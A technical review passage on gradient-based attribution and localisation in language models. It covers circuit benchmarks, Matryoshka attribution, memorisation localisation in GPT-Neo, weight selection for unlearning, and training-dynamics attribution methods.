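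Integrated gradients along a path between the two inputs, applied to connections, did best on average. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the sentences about names, its CMD was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for attribution patching and 0.72 for a random ranking. Patching every connection exactly gave 0.49, although it had the best score on the same task in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain this result. They also note, as Chang and colleagues do, that the effects of changing components separately may not predict the effect of changing them together.

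The benchmark includes one model with a known answer, which the researchers trained to complete the sentences about names using a circuit they had specified. The score here is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it:

| Method | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, moving activations directly | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 |
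| Attribution patching | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the inputs | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 |

The version of integrated gradients that did best overall ranks fourth here, slightly behind plain attribution patching. High faithfulness evidently doesn't guarantee that a method will be as good at recovering the true circuit. But this test covers one circuit in one model, and random rankings scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences may not mean much.

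Another track tests whether part of a model represents a particular intermediate value. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If a group of coordinates represents the carry, patching their values from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. This test is more demanding than ablation because it predicts a specific wrong answer. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better in this track than ordinary coordinates of the residual stream, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, though they are not MLP neurons.

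### How Matryoshka attribution learns a ranking

The older learned masks need a penalty that controls how many units they keep, and researchers have to train a new mask for each circuit size. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, learns one ranking for all sizes. Every unit has a score s_u, which starts at zero. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a contrast pair and a random budget k between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of units.
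2. Compute a mask value α_u = σ(s_u + c) for each unit, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choose the constant c so that the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, mixing each unit's activation with its value on the contrasting prompt in the proportions α_u and 1 − α_u.
4. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the original answer.
5. Backpropagate to the scores and adjust them to strengthen this preference.

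For three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget, so the larger circuit always contains the smaller one, which is why the method is named after Russian dolls. Because the budget changes at every step, the scores have to work for both small and large circuits.

The method is closely related to the gradient scores. With plain gradient descent, the change in a unit's score is proportional to:

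α_u (1 − α_u) (e_u − ē)

Here e_u is the metric's gradient times the activation difference, computed in the partly patched model, and ē is a weighted average of e over all units. A unit's score therefore rises if restoring it helps more than restoring an average unit. The factor α_u (1 − α_u) is 0.25 for a mask value of 0.5 but about 0.01 for a value of 0.99, so training concentrates on units near the boundary between inside and outside the circuit.

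Before the first step, all scores are zero and all mask values equal k/N. Every unit is therefore the same fraction t = k/N of the way from its contrasting activation to its original one, and a random budget picks a random point on this path. Averaged over budgets, the first update is a form of integrated gradients, minus the mean over all units. It weights the point t by 6t(1 − t), which is 1.5 in the middle of the path and 0.54 a tenth of the way along. After this step the scores differ, so the method, unlike integrated gradients, measures each unit in a model where the less important units are already mostly patched.

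### Scores and computation

Arora and colleagues tested their method on the benchmark's 12 combinations of task and model, then on individual MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B. The neuron tests used four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks, and scored each neuron separately at every token. Besides CPR, they report compactness, which is the share of examples where the circuit prefers the original answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. This gives small circuits much more weight. In the earlier example, A would have a compactness of 1 and B of about 0.38, if their answers changed at the same sizes as their faithfulness. The average results were:

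| Method | CPR, heads and MLP blocks | Compactness, heads and MLP blocks | CPR, neurons | Compactness, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | – | – |
| AttnLRP, a relative of RelP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary learned mask | 1.48 | 0.31 | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.22 | 0.56 |

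Matryoshka attribution has by far the highest CPR, especially for neurons. It also led the benchmark's public ranking for connections, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. But a CPR of 6.22 means that the circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer about sixfold on average, because they leave out neurons that counteract it. This may not suit a researcher who wants to know which neurons produce the model's normal behaviour. Integrated gradients is slightly better on compactness for neurons. Matryoshka attribution's compactness for neurons rises to 0.62 when small budgets are drawn more often, but its CPR falls to 3.90.

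The gradient methods' results also depend on implementation details. For heads and blocks, the average CPR of integrated gradients rose from 0.82 with five steps to 1.30 with ten, and 30 steps brought no further gain. Conductance, the more exact version for hidden units, averaged 0.83 with five steps, so using the simpler formula made little difference here. The gradient methods that performed poorly differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly on MLP blocks, and much less on attention heads.

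Matryoshka attribution took 500 backward passes per task for heads and blocks. Ten-step integrated gradients took 1,000 to 10,000 backward passes, and exact patching took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes. Training Matryoshka attribution ten times longer raised its CPR from 2.06 to 2.30. For neurons, Matryoshka attribution and integrated gradients each used 5,000 backward passes. Matryoshka attribution needed more tuning because the Adam optimiser's usual settings largely discard the size of each gradient. With those settings, it produced worse small circuits than integrated gradients did.

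These figures are for a ranking over a whole dataset. For a single contrast pair, gradient times difference needs only one backward pass, while a learned mask would need many training steps. Matryoshka attribution may also miss backup neurons, because its training objective rewards keeping a behaviour with as few units as possible.

### Bilodeau's theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that scores can be useless for some questions if the method that produces them is linear and has the sum property. Linear here means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties.

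Suppose we want to know whether the output rises or falls when one input increases slightly. The theorem says that if the range of possible models is wide enough, as it is for most neural networks, no test based only on such scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a fall in the output when there is one, and specificity is the probability of not reporting a fall when the output rises, each calculated for the model where it is lowest. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the example and any score, some model has that behaviour and that score, because the model's output can vary as needed between the example and the baseline.

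For instance, the functions f(n) = n and h(n) = 3n − 2n² both go from 0 to 1 as n goes from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients gives n a score of 1 in both cases. The ordinary gradient at n = 1 distinguishes them, because it is 1 for f and −1 for h.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems in typical cases. For a simple family of random polynomials, the score had the wrong sign 25% to 50% of the time when used to predict a small change. In trained networks, integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing on both tabular data and images. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data but not on images.

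Activation patching measures the effect of a different change. Patching n from 1 to 0 lowers both f and h by exactly 1, as their scores predict. Despite the theorem, we can therefore use integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching one neuron, provided the path moves only that neuron. But the theorem is a reason not to use the same score to predict what happens if we strengthen the neuron slightly.

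Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their learned masks, which have neither property. Adding 10 to every score leaves the masks unchanged because the constant c falls by 10, so the sum of the scores is arbitrary. The method isn't linear either. With only one unit, the mask value always equals the budget, so the score stays at zero whatever the unit does. They also argue that their method is what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, "a method that directly optimizes the task".

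This reply is correct, but falling outside the theorem's scope doesn't show that a ranking predicts small changes any better. Two models that respond in opposite ways to a slight increase in a neuron could still have the same ranking. The benchmark also favours Matryoshka attribution, because the method trains on almost the same quantity that CPR measures, though on different examples. Planted memories provide more independent evidence for learned masks in general, because a mask's training objective contains no information about which neurons the researchers chose.

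## Mapping loss onto weights with contrasting training sets

Activations exist only while a model processes a text, so anything the model retains from training has to be in its weights. Researchers who want to remove a memorised passage or a dangerous skill therefore often map gradients onto weights instead of neurons. They compute one map for text that contains the passage or uses the skill and another for text that doesn't, then look for weights with much larger gradients in the first. But a weight's gradient depends partly on how well the model has learned the text, so this comparison can miss the weights that matter most.

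### Why well-learned text has small gradients

A weight gradient shows where a small change would alter the loss, not where the model stores an ability. Suppose the loss on a memorised address depends on one weight w as (w − 3)², and training has brought w to 3. The gradient is 2(w − 3) = 0, the same as for a weight that has no effect on this loss, yet setting w to zero would raise the loss by 9. Multiplying the weight by its gradient doesn't help, because 3 × 0 is also zero.

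Real models rarely reach a gradient of exactly zero, but they come close on text they know well. We can write the error signal at the output as a product:

error = p − e = (1 − p(t)) (q − e)

Here p is the vector of the model's probabilities, e is 1 for the right token t and 0 for all others, and q contains the model's probabilities for the wrong tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. The factor 1 − p(t) multiplies the gradient of every weight. It is 0.01 when the right token has a probability of 0.99 and 0.5 when the probability is 0.5, so, other things being equal, gradients throughout the model are 50 times smaller for the well-learned token.

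Comparing the gradients directly can therefore be misleading. Suppose that, per unit of output error, a weight has a gradient of 10 on memorised text and 1 on other text. With the two probabilities above, its actual gradients are 0.1 and 0.5. The weight appears to matter more for the other text, although its gradient per unit of error is ten times as large on the memorised text.

The most direct correction is to multiply each token's loss by 1/(1 − p(t)), treated as a constant, before the backward pass. Correcting token by token is better than rescaling the finished map, because a passage usually mixes tokens to which the model assigns high probability with tokens to which it assigns low probability. The multiplier needs a cap, since it reaches 10,000 at a probability of 0.9999 and would amplify numerical noise. A simpler option is to divide each map by its total and compare the shares of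 different layers or matrices. Shares show how sensitivity is distributed but not how large it is, and one layer's share can rise just because another's has fallen. None of these corrections can recover a weight whose gradient is zero because training has already found its best value.

### Memorised paragraphs in GPT-Neo

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) compared weight gradients on memorised and non-memorised text in GPT-Neo 125M, a small 12-layer model with public training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from that data, had it choose the most probable token at each step, and counted how many of the next 50 tokens it reproduced before its first mistake. They classed the 442 paragraphs for which it reproduced all 50 as memorised, and the 12,422 for which it reproduced at most ten as non-memorised.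 They left the remaining 586 out of the main comparison.

Memorisation in this sense only requires the right token to be more probable than every alternative, so the model can still be uncertain. For five memorised paragraphs that the paper lists, the average loss per token was between 0.26 and 1.07, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 0.77 to 0.34.

The researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens for batches of 50 paragraphs of each kind. They then reduced each weight matrix to a single score, the largest absolute gradient of any weight in it:

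score(layer l, matrix c) = max over weights d of |∂L/∂θ_l,c,d|

Each layer has 50 matrices. Each of the 12 attention heads has four (query, key, value and output), and the MLP has two (input and output). Across all layers, the map has 600 scores.

The paper describes the pattern across layers in two ways that appear to conflict. Its abstract says that memorised paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers than non-memorised ones, while a figure caption associates them with lower absolute gradients there. The sums of the scores, which the paper also gives for partly memorised text, settle the question:

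| Tokens reproduced | Sum, all layers | Sum, layers 0–5 | Sum, layers 6–11 | Share in layers 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 53.01 | 15.54 | 37.47 | 29% |
| 11–29 | 27.14 | 10.83 | 16.30 | 40% |
| 30–49 | 14.30 | 7.67 | 6.64 | 54% |
| 50 | 9.71 | 5.70 | 4.01 | 59% |

The caption is correct that memorised paragraphs have smaller absolute gradients in every layer. The abstract's claim holds only for shares of the total gradient, of which lower layers account for 59% for memorised paragraphs and 29% for non-memorised ones.

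The model's greater confidence can't fully explain this pattern, because a common factor would shrink the sums equally in all layers. The sums for memorised paragraphs are 2.2 to 3.8 times smaller than for non-memorised ones in layers 0 to 5, and 5.8 to 12.9 times smaller in layers 6 to 11. The steady shift between the four groups also makes a sampling accident less likely. But the sums measure only sensitivity, so the upper layers may contribute just as much to reciting a memorised paragraph and have small gradients because training has little left to improve there.

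The two sets differ in type of text as well as in memorisation. The memorised examples the paper lists are web page code, newsletter sign-up notices and a trademark notice from Major League Baseball. Stoehr and colleagues removed paragraphs with words such as "copyright" and "license" to make the set more diverse, but they did not match the two sets by type of text. Some of the shift towards lower layers could therefore come from boilerplate and code rather than from memorisation.

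### Matrices instead of neurons

Taking the maximum makes the map easy to read but discards every gradient except the largest in each matrix. Suppose one matrix has a single weight with a gradient of 0.10 and zeros elsewhere, and another has 1,000 weights with gradients of 0.09. The first matrix gets the higher score, but a small gradient descent step reduces the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared gradients, which is 0.01 for the first matrix and 8.1 for the second. Large matrices are also more likely to contain an extreme value, and an MLP matrix in this model has 48 times as many weights as one of a head's matrices.

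The map doesn't locate neurons either, because it has only two scores for all 3,072 neurons in a layer's MLP, and neither shows which neuron the largest gradient belongs to. To map neurons, the researchers would have to group the gradients by neuron, using each neuron's input and output weights.

The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out most. A head's value matrix determines what information the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Stoehr and colleagues found that this head attended more to distinctive words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" than to punctuation and common words. Across 1,000 paragraphs, the correlation between its attention to a token and the token's frequency was −0.97. They suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest.

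In another experiment that fits this idea, replacing the word "email" in one sign-up notice with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. On average, though, memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt. Replacing one prompt token shortened the match by 12.19 tokens for memorised paragraphs and 33.12 for non-memorised ones.

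The evidence that this head is responsible for memorisation is limited. Fewer than half of the 1,000 paragraphs can have been memorised, so the head seems to attend to rare words in general and might help with any text in which they are informative. The researchers also patched activations between memorised paragraphs and versions with one word replaced, which implicated other components. Patching tests how a changed word affects the next wrong token, whereas the gradient measures where the loss is sensitive. Even so, the disagreement means that the gradient alone can't establish the head's role.

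### A contrastive objective without a contrast

To separate memorisation from general language ability, Stoehr and colleagues adapted an objective from Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, who had concluded that memorisation is confined to a small set of neurons spread over several layers. The version for language models is:

CO(θ) = −L(memorised; θ) + KL(non-memorised; θ, θ₀)

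θ denotes the current weights and θ₀ the original ones. Minimising the first term makes the memorised paragraph less probable, and minimising the second, a KL divergence, keeps predictions on non-memorised paragraphs close to those of the original model.

This objective is sensible for training but flawed as the basis for a map. The KL term is at its minimum at the original weights, so its gradient there is zero. KL divergence fails as a metric for attribution patching for the same reason. The gradient of the whole objective is therefore the memorised paragraphs' loss gradient with the sign reversed. The non-memorised paragraphs have no effect on the map, and neither does the reversed sign, because the map uses absolute values.

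The researchers computed the objective for 50 memorised paragraphs, each with a random batch of non-memorised ones, and combined the gradients. They report that the resulting contrastive map resembles the earlier maps and that the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stands out in both settings. However, they don't describe changing the weights before this calculation. If they took the gradients at the original weights, the contrastive map contains no contrast, and they computed nearly the same quantity twice. We should then expect the maps to agree, and their agreement doesn't confirm that the head is specific to memorised text.

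There are several ways to include the contrast. The researcher could take a few training steps first, after which the KL term has a gradient, or replace the KL term with the ordinary loss on the non-memorised paragraphs. A third way is to use the KL term's curvature. For a small change Δ to one weight, the objective changes by about:

−gΔ + ½FΔ²

where g is the gradient of the memorised loss and F is the curvature of the KL term. The best change is Δ = g/F, which improves the objective by g²/(2F). Suppose two weights both have g = 0.2, but F is 0.1 for the first and 4 for the second. Their possible improvements are 0.2 and 0.005, although the gradient map gives them the same score. The first weight can change the memorised text with much less disturbance to the rest. This calculation treats each weight separately, so it misses cases where a change to one weight could offset the damage from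 another.

### Training only the weights with the largest gradients

Stoehr and colleagues tested their localisation by selecting the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients and training only those for ten steps. This is about 85,000 of the roughly 85 million weights in GPT-Neo 125M, excluding embeddings and bias terms. For comparison, they trained all the weights and a random 0.1% in separate runs. They also tried a second objective, editing, which trains the model to produce a specific alternative continuation instead of only making the memorised one less likely.

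The table shows how many of the original 50 tokens the model still produced before the first difference. The first number is for memorised paragraphs, where lower is better, and the second is for the model's original continuations of non-memorised paragraphs, where higher is better:

| Weights trained | Unlearning | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.90 / 45.11 | 25.65 / 37.57 |
| Largest 0.1% of gradients | 26.75 / 45.84 | 33.65 / 38.67 |
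| Random 0.1% | 49.80 / 44.86 | 49.80 / 44.86 |

For unlearning, training only the selected weights worked as well as training the whole model, while training random weights had almost no effect on memorised text. For editing, the paper describes training the selected weights as equally effective, but this left 33.65 tokens intact, while training all weights left 25.65. The figures for the random weights are identical in the two experiments, which would be surprising if they came from separate training runs.

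The result shows that the gradient identified weights that can change the memorised text, but it is much weaker evidence of where that text is stored. The experiment used the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves every weight by about the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. Weights chosen for their large gradients should therefore affect the loss more than random ones, whether or not they store anything. It would be more informative to train random weights until the same amount of memorised text is erased, then compare the damage to other text. Another useful control would be the weights with the largest gradients on non-memorised paragraphs.

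The amount of forgetting is also uncertain. Because the count stops at the first difference, one changed token in the middle of a paragraph halves the score even if the model could recite everything after it. The non-memorised continuations seem fragile too. Changing the random weights shortened them by about five tokens while leaving memorised text almost untouched, so the difference of 0.73 between changing all weights and changing only the selected ones is weak evidence that selection protects other text.

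If the researchers chose the weights at the starting point, the KL term did not affect which weights they chose and could protect the model's behavior on other text only during the later steps. The selection also stayed fixed throughout, although Chen and colleagues found that the important components can shift during fine-tuning.

### Weighing forgetting against retention

Other methods choose weights using gradients from both sets. An early example is Yu and colleagues' work on social bias. According to *SIMU* (2025), it partitions gradients on contrastive examples to find the weights to fine-tune. Unlearning researchers, who try to remove specific knowledge from trained models, call the two sets the forget set and the retain set.

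Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, derive a score from the question of what happens to forgetting if we change one weight and let the model readjust to preserve its performance on the retain set. Let g_f be the gradient of the forget loss, which unlearning tries to minimise. In the simplest case this is the ordinary loss on the forget set with the sign reversed. Let g_r be the gradient of the retain loss. The score of weight i is:

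S_i = θ_i g_f,i − (1/γ) g_r,i g_f,i

The first term is the weight times its gradient, as in the attribution scores for neurons. The second term estimates the effect of the readjustment. Calculating this effect exactly would require the curvature of the retain loss for all pairs of weights, so Jia and colleagues assume that every weight has the same curvature γ and that no two weights interact.

Suppose two weights both have a value of 0.5 and a forget gradient of 0.2, but their retain gradients are 0 and 0.3. With γ = 1, the first weight scores 0.10 and the second scores 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. The method ranks the first weight higher, which seems right, because changing it doesn't affect the retain set. With γ = 0.1, the first weight still scores 0.10, but the second scores 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. Jia and colleagues rank weights by the magnitude of the score, so the second weight comes first, even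 though changing it affects both sets.

This matters for their experiments, where γ was usually too extreme to identify weights that belong specifically to the forget set. They set it to 10⁻⁶ for two of their four tasks. In a model with seven billion weights, a gradient of length 1 has a typical value of about 10⁻⁵ per weight. Dividing this by 10⁻⁶ gives about 10, far more than a typical weight, so the second term dominates and the method mostly selects weights with large gradients on both sets. For the other two tasks they set γ to 10⁴ and 10⁶, which makes the second term negligible, so the score ignores the retain set.

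The method worked best when it selected between 80% and 95% of the weights, so in practice it freezes the remaining 5% to 20%. With 80% selected in Llama2-7B-chat, it selected more heavily from the MLP matrices and the attention value and output matrices than from the query and key matrices.

Freezing the rest did help with unlearning. The next table shows results for facts about fictional authors, with average scores for forgetting first and for retained abilities second. Higher is better for both:

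| Unlearning procedure | All weights | Random selection | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.516 / 0.812 | 0.495 / 0.809 | 0.535 / 0.813 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.958 / 0.562 | 0.955 / 0.423 | 0.960 / 0.619 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.723 / 0.889 | 0.719 / 0.877 | 0.742 / 0.894 |

The first procedure raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The second treats the forget set's answers as examples of what not to say, and the third trains the model to decline to answer. The gains in forgetting are small, but under the second procedure the choice of weights clearly affects how well the model retains its other abilities. The benefit was larger on a test of hazardous knowledge. Gradient difference on all weights reduced a model's accuracy on general knowledge from 58.2% to 44.6%. With WAGLE, accuracy fell to 55.3%, and the model also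 forgot more. Computing the scores took about four minutes, compared with 30 minutes for the unlearning.

A better trade-off is a good reason to use such a score, but it doesn't show that the selected weights contain the knowledge. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several unlearning methods target the right weights by planting personal details of invented people in known weights of two OLMo models. One of the methods, MemFlex, uses gradients to find the modules where the forget and retain sets diverge. The researchers ranked weights by how much unlearning had changed them, then measured the probability that a weight containing forget data ranked above one that didn't. For email addresses in the smaller model, no existing method exceeded 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. A method that was given the right weights reached 0.915.

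The low scores partly result from the experiment's design, which stored each group of people's details in a random 5% of the individual weights, scattered over most of the model. Every module and every neuron therefore contains about the same share of the planted weights, so a method that selects whole modules has little chance of separating them. Details learned in ordinary training may be less scattered. The experiment does show that erasing an answer doesn't require changing the weights that store it. A method called SimNPO reduced the share of correctly reproduced tokens in email addresses to 17.7%, though it had almost no precision in finding those weights. In most comparisons, however, further fine-tuning on other people's details brought back more of the erased information after this kind of unlearning than after unlearning in the right weights.

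Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate cleanly. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and three unlearning algorithms, and found better trade-offs between forgetting and retention in models with more disentangled representations. If the same weights serve both sets, a more accurate gradient score will show the overlap but can't remove it.

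### Gradients follow the form of an answer

A clear difference between the gradients of two sets of text may still come from how the answers look. The paper introducing LESS, a method that selects training examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task, argued that this similarity reflects the reasoning a task requires, not only surface form. Others found that it depended mostly on the format of the answers.

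In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied content and answer format separately. They rewrote questions from each of five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, mathematics, science and code, in seven answer formats. The formats fall into three classes: two-way judgements such as true or false, a choice among four labels such as A to D, and structured text in JSON. For 64 examples of each of the 35 combinations, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer, excluding the embedding weights so that shared vocabulary could not directly make the gradients similar.

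They compared gradients by their cosine, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Gradients of individual examples are noisy, so they divided the average cosine between two datasets by a measure of how consistent each dataset is internally:

corrected similarity = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) × c(B, B))

For example, if the average cosine is 0.08 between two datasets and 0.2 within each, the corrected similarity is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4. The researchers found about this similarity between different benchmarks with the same answer format. Between versions of the same benchmark in two different classes of format, the similarity was close to zero, no higher than between datasets that shared neither benchmark nor class. This ordering was the same in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and at checkpoints from early pretraining onwards.

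LESS's selections showed the same bias. For a target benchmark with multiple-choice questions, it chose examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the available data. For a target that requires written reasoning, it chose worked solutions at 2.4 times their share, and for a target with short answers, it chose examples in that format at 1.9 times their share. These selections may still be useful, since training on the right format can improve a benchmark score, but the examples don't necessarily require the same knowledge or reasoning as the target.

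Gradients may still contain information about content. Two trivia questions usually concern different facts, so whatever their gradients contain about those facts will mostly cancel in an average over pairs, and the correction treats it as noise. The researchers also measured the loss on very short answers, often a single letter, which left little room for content. And similarity across the whole gradient can hide a small group of weights that does follow the task. The result applies most directly to maps averaged over a dataset, the kind most researchers use.

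For such maps, both sides of a contrast should have the same format. Suppose a weight has these gradients:

| | Letter answers | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| History | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Within either answer format, the difference between mathematics and history is only 0.1. Comparing mathematics questions that have letter answers with history questions that have true-or-false answers adds another 0.3 from the format. The total difference of 0.4 makes the weight look specialised for mathematics. Computing the difference separately in two or more formats, and keeping the weights for which the results agree, removes most of this error.

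Unlearning studies don't always match the type of content in the forget and retain sets. Boglioni and colleagues found that some methods performed badly when both sets contained the same type of personal detail, so they always used different types, such as email addresses in one set and phone numbers in the other. A method can then succeed by suppressing everything that looks like an email address, without distinguishing one person's details from another's. For memorised paragraphs, a fair comparison would match each one with an unfamiliar text of the same kind. For example, a newsletter notice the model recites could be paired with a newly written one of similar length and wording.

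## Following the neurons that training changes

A gradient map of a finished model misses weights that training has already brought to their best values, because their gradients are zero. For example, if a weight w contributes (w − 3)² to the loss on a memorised address, its gradient is zero once training has moved it to 3. But if w started at 0, its gradient was −6 at first, and moving it to 3 lowered the loss by 9. Gradients recorded during training can therefore reveal weights that the later map misses. It is less clear whether they also reveal neurons that researchers could not find from the finished model's activations.

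### One gradient for every training example

A 2023 forum post, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, describes an early attempt to find out. The researchers trained a three-layer language model with 12.2 million parameters on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded every change to its weights. At first they recorded one change per batch of 20 examples, but saw no relationship between the changes and the text. They then computed a separate gradient for each 35-token example and summed these gradients to update the model.

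The records took up 882 GB, even though they left out the embeddings, which make up more than 90% of this model. That is about the expected size, since five passes through the data give 292,800 examples, and each example needs a four-byte number for each of roughly 0.7 million weights. The post estimates that the records for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take up 490 exabytes, over 500 million times as much.

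Most of the changes were noise, so the researchers kept only the largest ones in each training step, with a cutoff equivalent to about 0.13% of the model's parameters. For each weight, they collected the examples that had caused its large changes and looked for words that were unusually common in them. Ranking words by count produced "the" and "of", while ranking by relative frequency produced words that appeared only three or four times. The method that worked dropped rare words, kept those with the highest relative frequency, and then took the most common of these. For one weight, it picked out "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", which were six to ten times as common in its examples as in the training data overall.

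Weights with large changes often came from the same column of a weight matrix, so the researchers pooled the examples for each column and called the column a neuron. In the usual layout, a column of the MLP's second matrix contains one neuron's output weights, but a column of the first matrix contains the weights that multiply one coordinate of the MLP's input vector. The researchers tested a column by ablating it and counting how often the model's most probable next word changed.

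### The "war" and "season" neurons

Neuron 96 in the third layer changed sharply on examples that contained "war". The model predicted "war" at 232 positions before or after the researchers ablated this neuron, and the ablation changed 130 of those predictions (56%). In the examples the post lists, the model switched to "war" from another word, so the neuron apparently suppresses "war". Ablation also changed 56% of the 25 predictions that involved "brigade" and all seven that involved "kakapo", although the rule had flagged neither word.

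The evidence for a "season" neuron is much weaker. This unit, a column of the first matrix, changed most on examples with "season", "league" and "game". Ablating it changed only 18 of 130 predictions involving "season" (13.8%), the same rate as for "forces", a word that the rule had not flagged and that has no particular connection with sport. The ablation is therefore not evidence that the unit has a special role in predicting sports words.

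The method flagged 46 neurons, and the researchers could link 23 of them to particular words. All 23 were in the last of the three layers. Ablating one flagged neuron in the first layer changed predictions involving 330 words, but the rule had identified only eight of them, mostly digits. Early neurons may build features that later layers use in many ways, in which case no short list of words would describe them. The rule may also favour some layers over others, because it compares the raw size of changes across the whole model.

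The researchers then checked whether the finished model's activations would point to the same neurons. They ran the model on all the training text and listed the ten neurons with the highest average activations on "war" and the ten with the lowest. Neuron 96 was on neither list, so they concluded that the gradient records had provided information that these averages didn't.

This comparison uses a weak baseline, because a neuron that is highly active on every word will also rank high for "war". Subtracting each neuron's average activation on other words would be fairer. A contrastive gradient on the finished model would be a stronger baseline and takes one backward pass and no recording, but the post does not try one. The post also does not ablate random neurons from the same layer, and it tests each neuron on the same examples used to flag it. The experiment shows that large weight changes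 can lead to a neuron that influences a word, but a better method might have found the same neuron from the finished model alone.

### Retraining without the influential examples

Changing the training data and training again is a more convincing way to link a unit to its data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this with Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They studied attention heads, mainly induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by making "B" more likely after "A B … A". For each training example, they compared the gradient of its loss with the gradient of a measure of how well the head continues such patterns. They used only the head's own weights and corrected for the curvature of the loss.

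They then retrained the models through the period when the heads form. When they blocked the gradients from the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, the heads developed later or more weakly. Repeating those examples made the heads develop sooner, while blocking or repeating random examples made little difference. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. The heads eventually became about equally strong with or without these examples, so the examples mostly affected how quickly the heads formed. The same calculation can be done for a neuron's weights, but the retraining experiments covered only attention heads.

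### Dividing a change in loss among weights and steps

The outlier rule ignores nearly all of the recorded changes. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, instead account for every change. For a text x, the contribution of weight i in training step s is:

contribution(i, s) = (average of ∂L_x/∂w_i during the step) × (change in w_i during the step)

This is integrated gradients applied to weights instead of activations, so it has the sum property, which means that the contributions of all weights in all steps add up to the total change in the loss on x. Each weight's change can also be divided among the training examples in the batch, earlier gradients that the optimiser carries forward, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Suppose a weight falls by 0.2 in one step, 0.15 because of example A and 0.05 because of weight decay. If the average gradient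 is 0.5, the loss on x falls by 0.1, of which 0.075 comes from A and 0.025 from weight decay.

The accounting is exact if the average gradient is accurate. Eichin and colleagues checked this on two image classifiers and a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. With 100 points per training step, the contributions reproduced all of the models' decisions. With ten points, they reproduced only 74.8% of the transformer's. The researchers point out that the method is not designed to give causal explanations. If example A had been missing, every later step would have been different too, and the contributions don't include this.

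The addition model first memorised its training problems and only much later learned to solve new ones. Its output layer contributed most while it was memorising, and the attention and first MLP matrix became more important shortly before it began to generalise. To test their role, the researchers copied these middle layers from the finished model into a model whose other weights were random. This model learned to solve new problems within 200 steps, without first going through a memorisation stage.

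They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Since they had only 37 checkpoints from its training, they simulated one training step at each. MLP layers accounted for most of the improvement until about step 60,000, after which attention layers became more important. The paper reports no results for individual neurons, but one could score a neuron by adding the contributions of its input and output weights.

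### Why some memorised text needs repetition

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used the same accounting to study how Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters memorise text. A text counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. For each model, they chose 32 memorised texts that occur more than five times in the training data and 32 that occur at most five times, plus 64 texts that the model had not memorised, split the same way. At each checkpoint, they simulated an update from the text itself and another from ordinary training data.

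An update's effect on a text's loss is the product of the update's size, the loss's sensitivity to the weights, and the cosine between the update and the direction that would lower the loss. A negative cosine means the update raises the loss. In Pythia-1B, between a text and its own update, this cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequently repeated memorised texts, about 0.25 for rare memorised texts, and about 0.18 for other texts.

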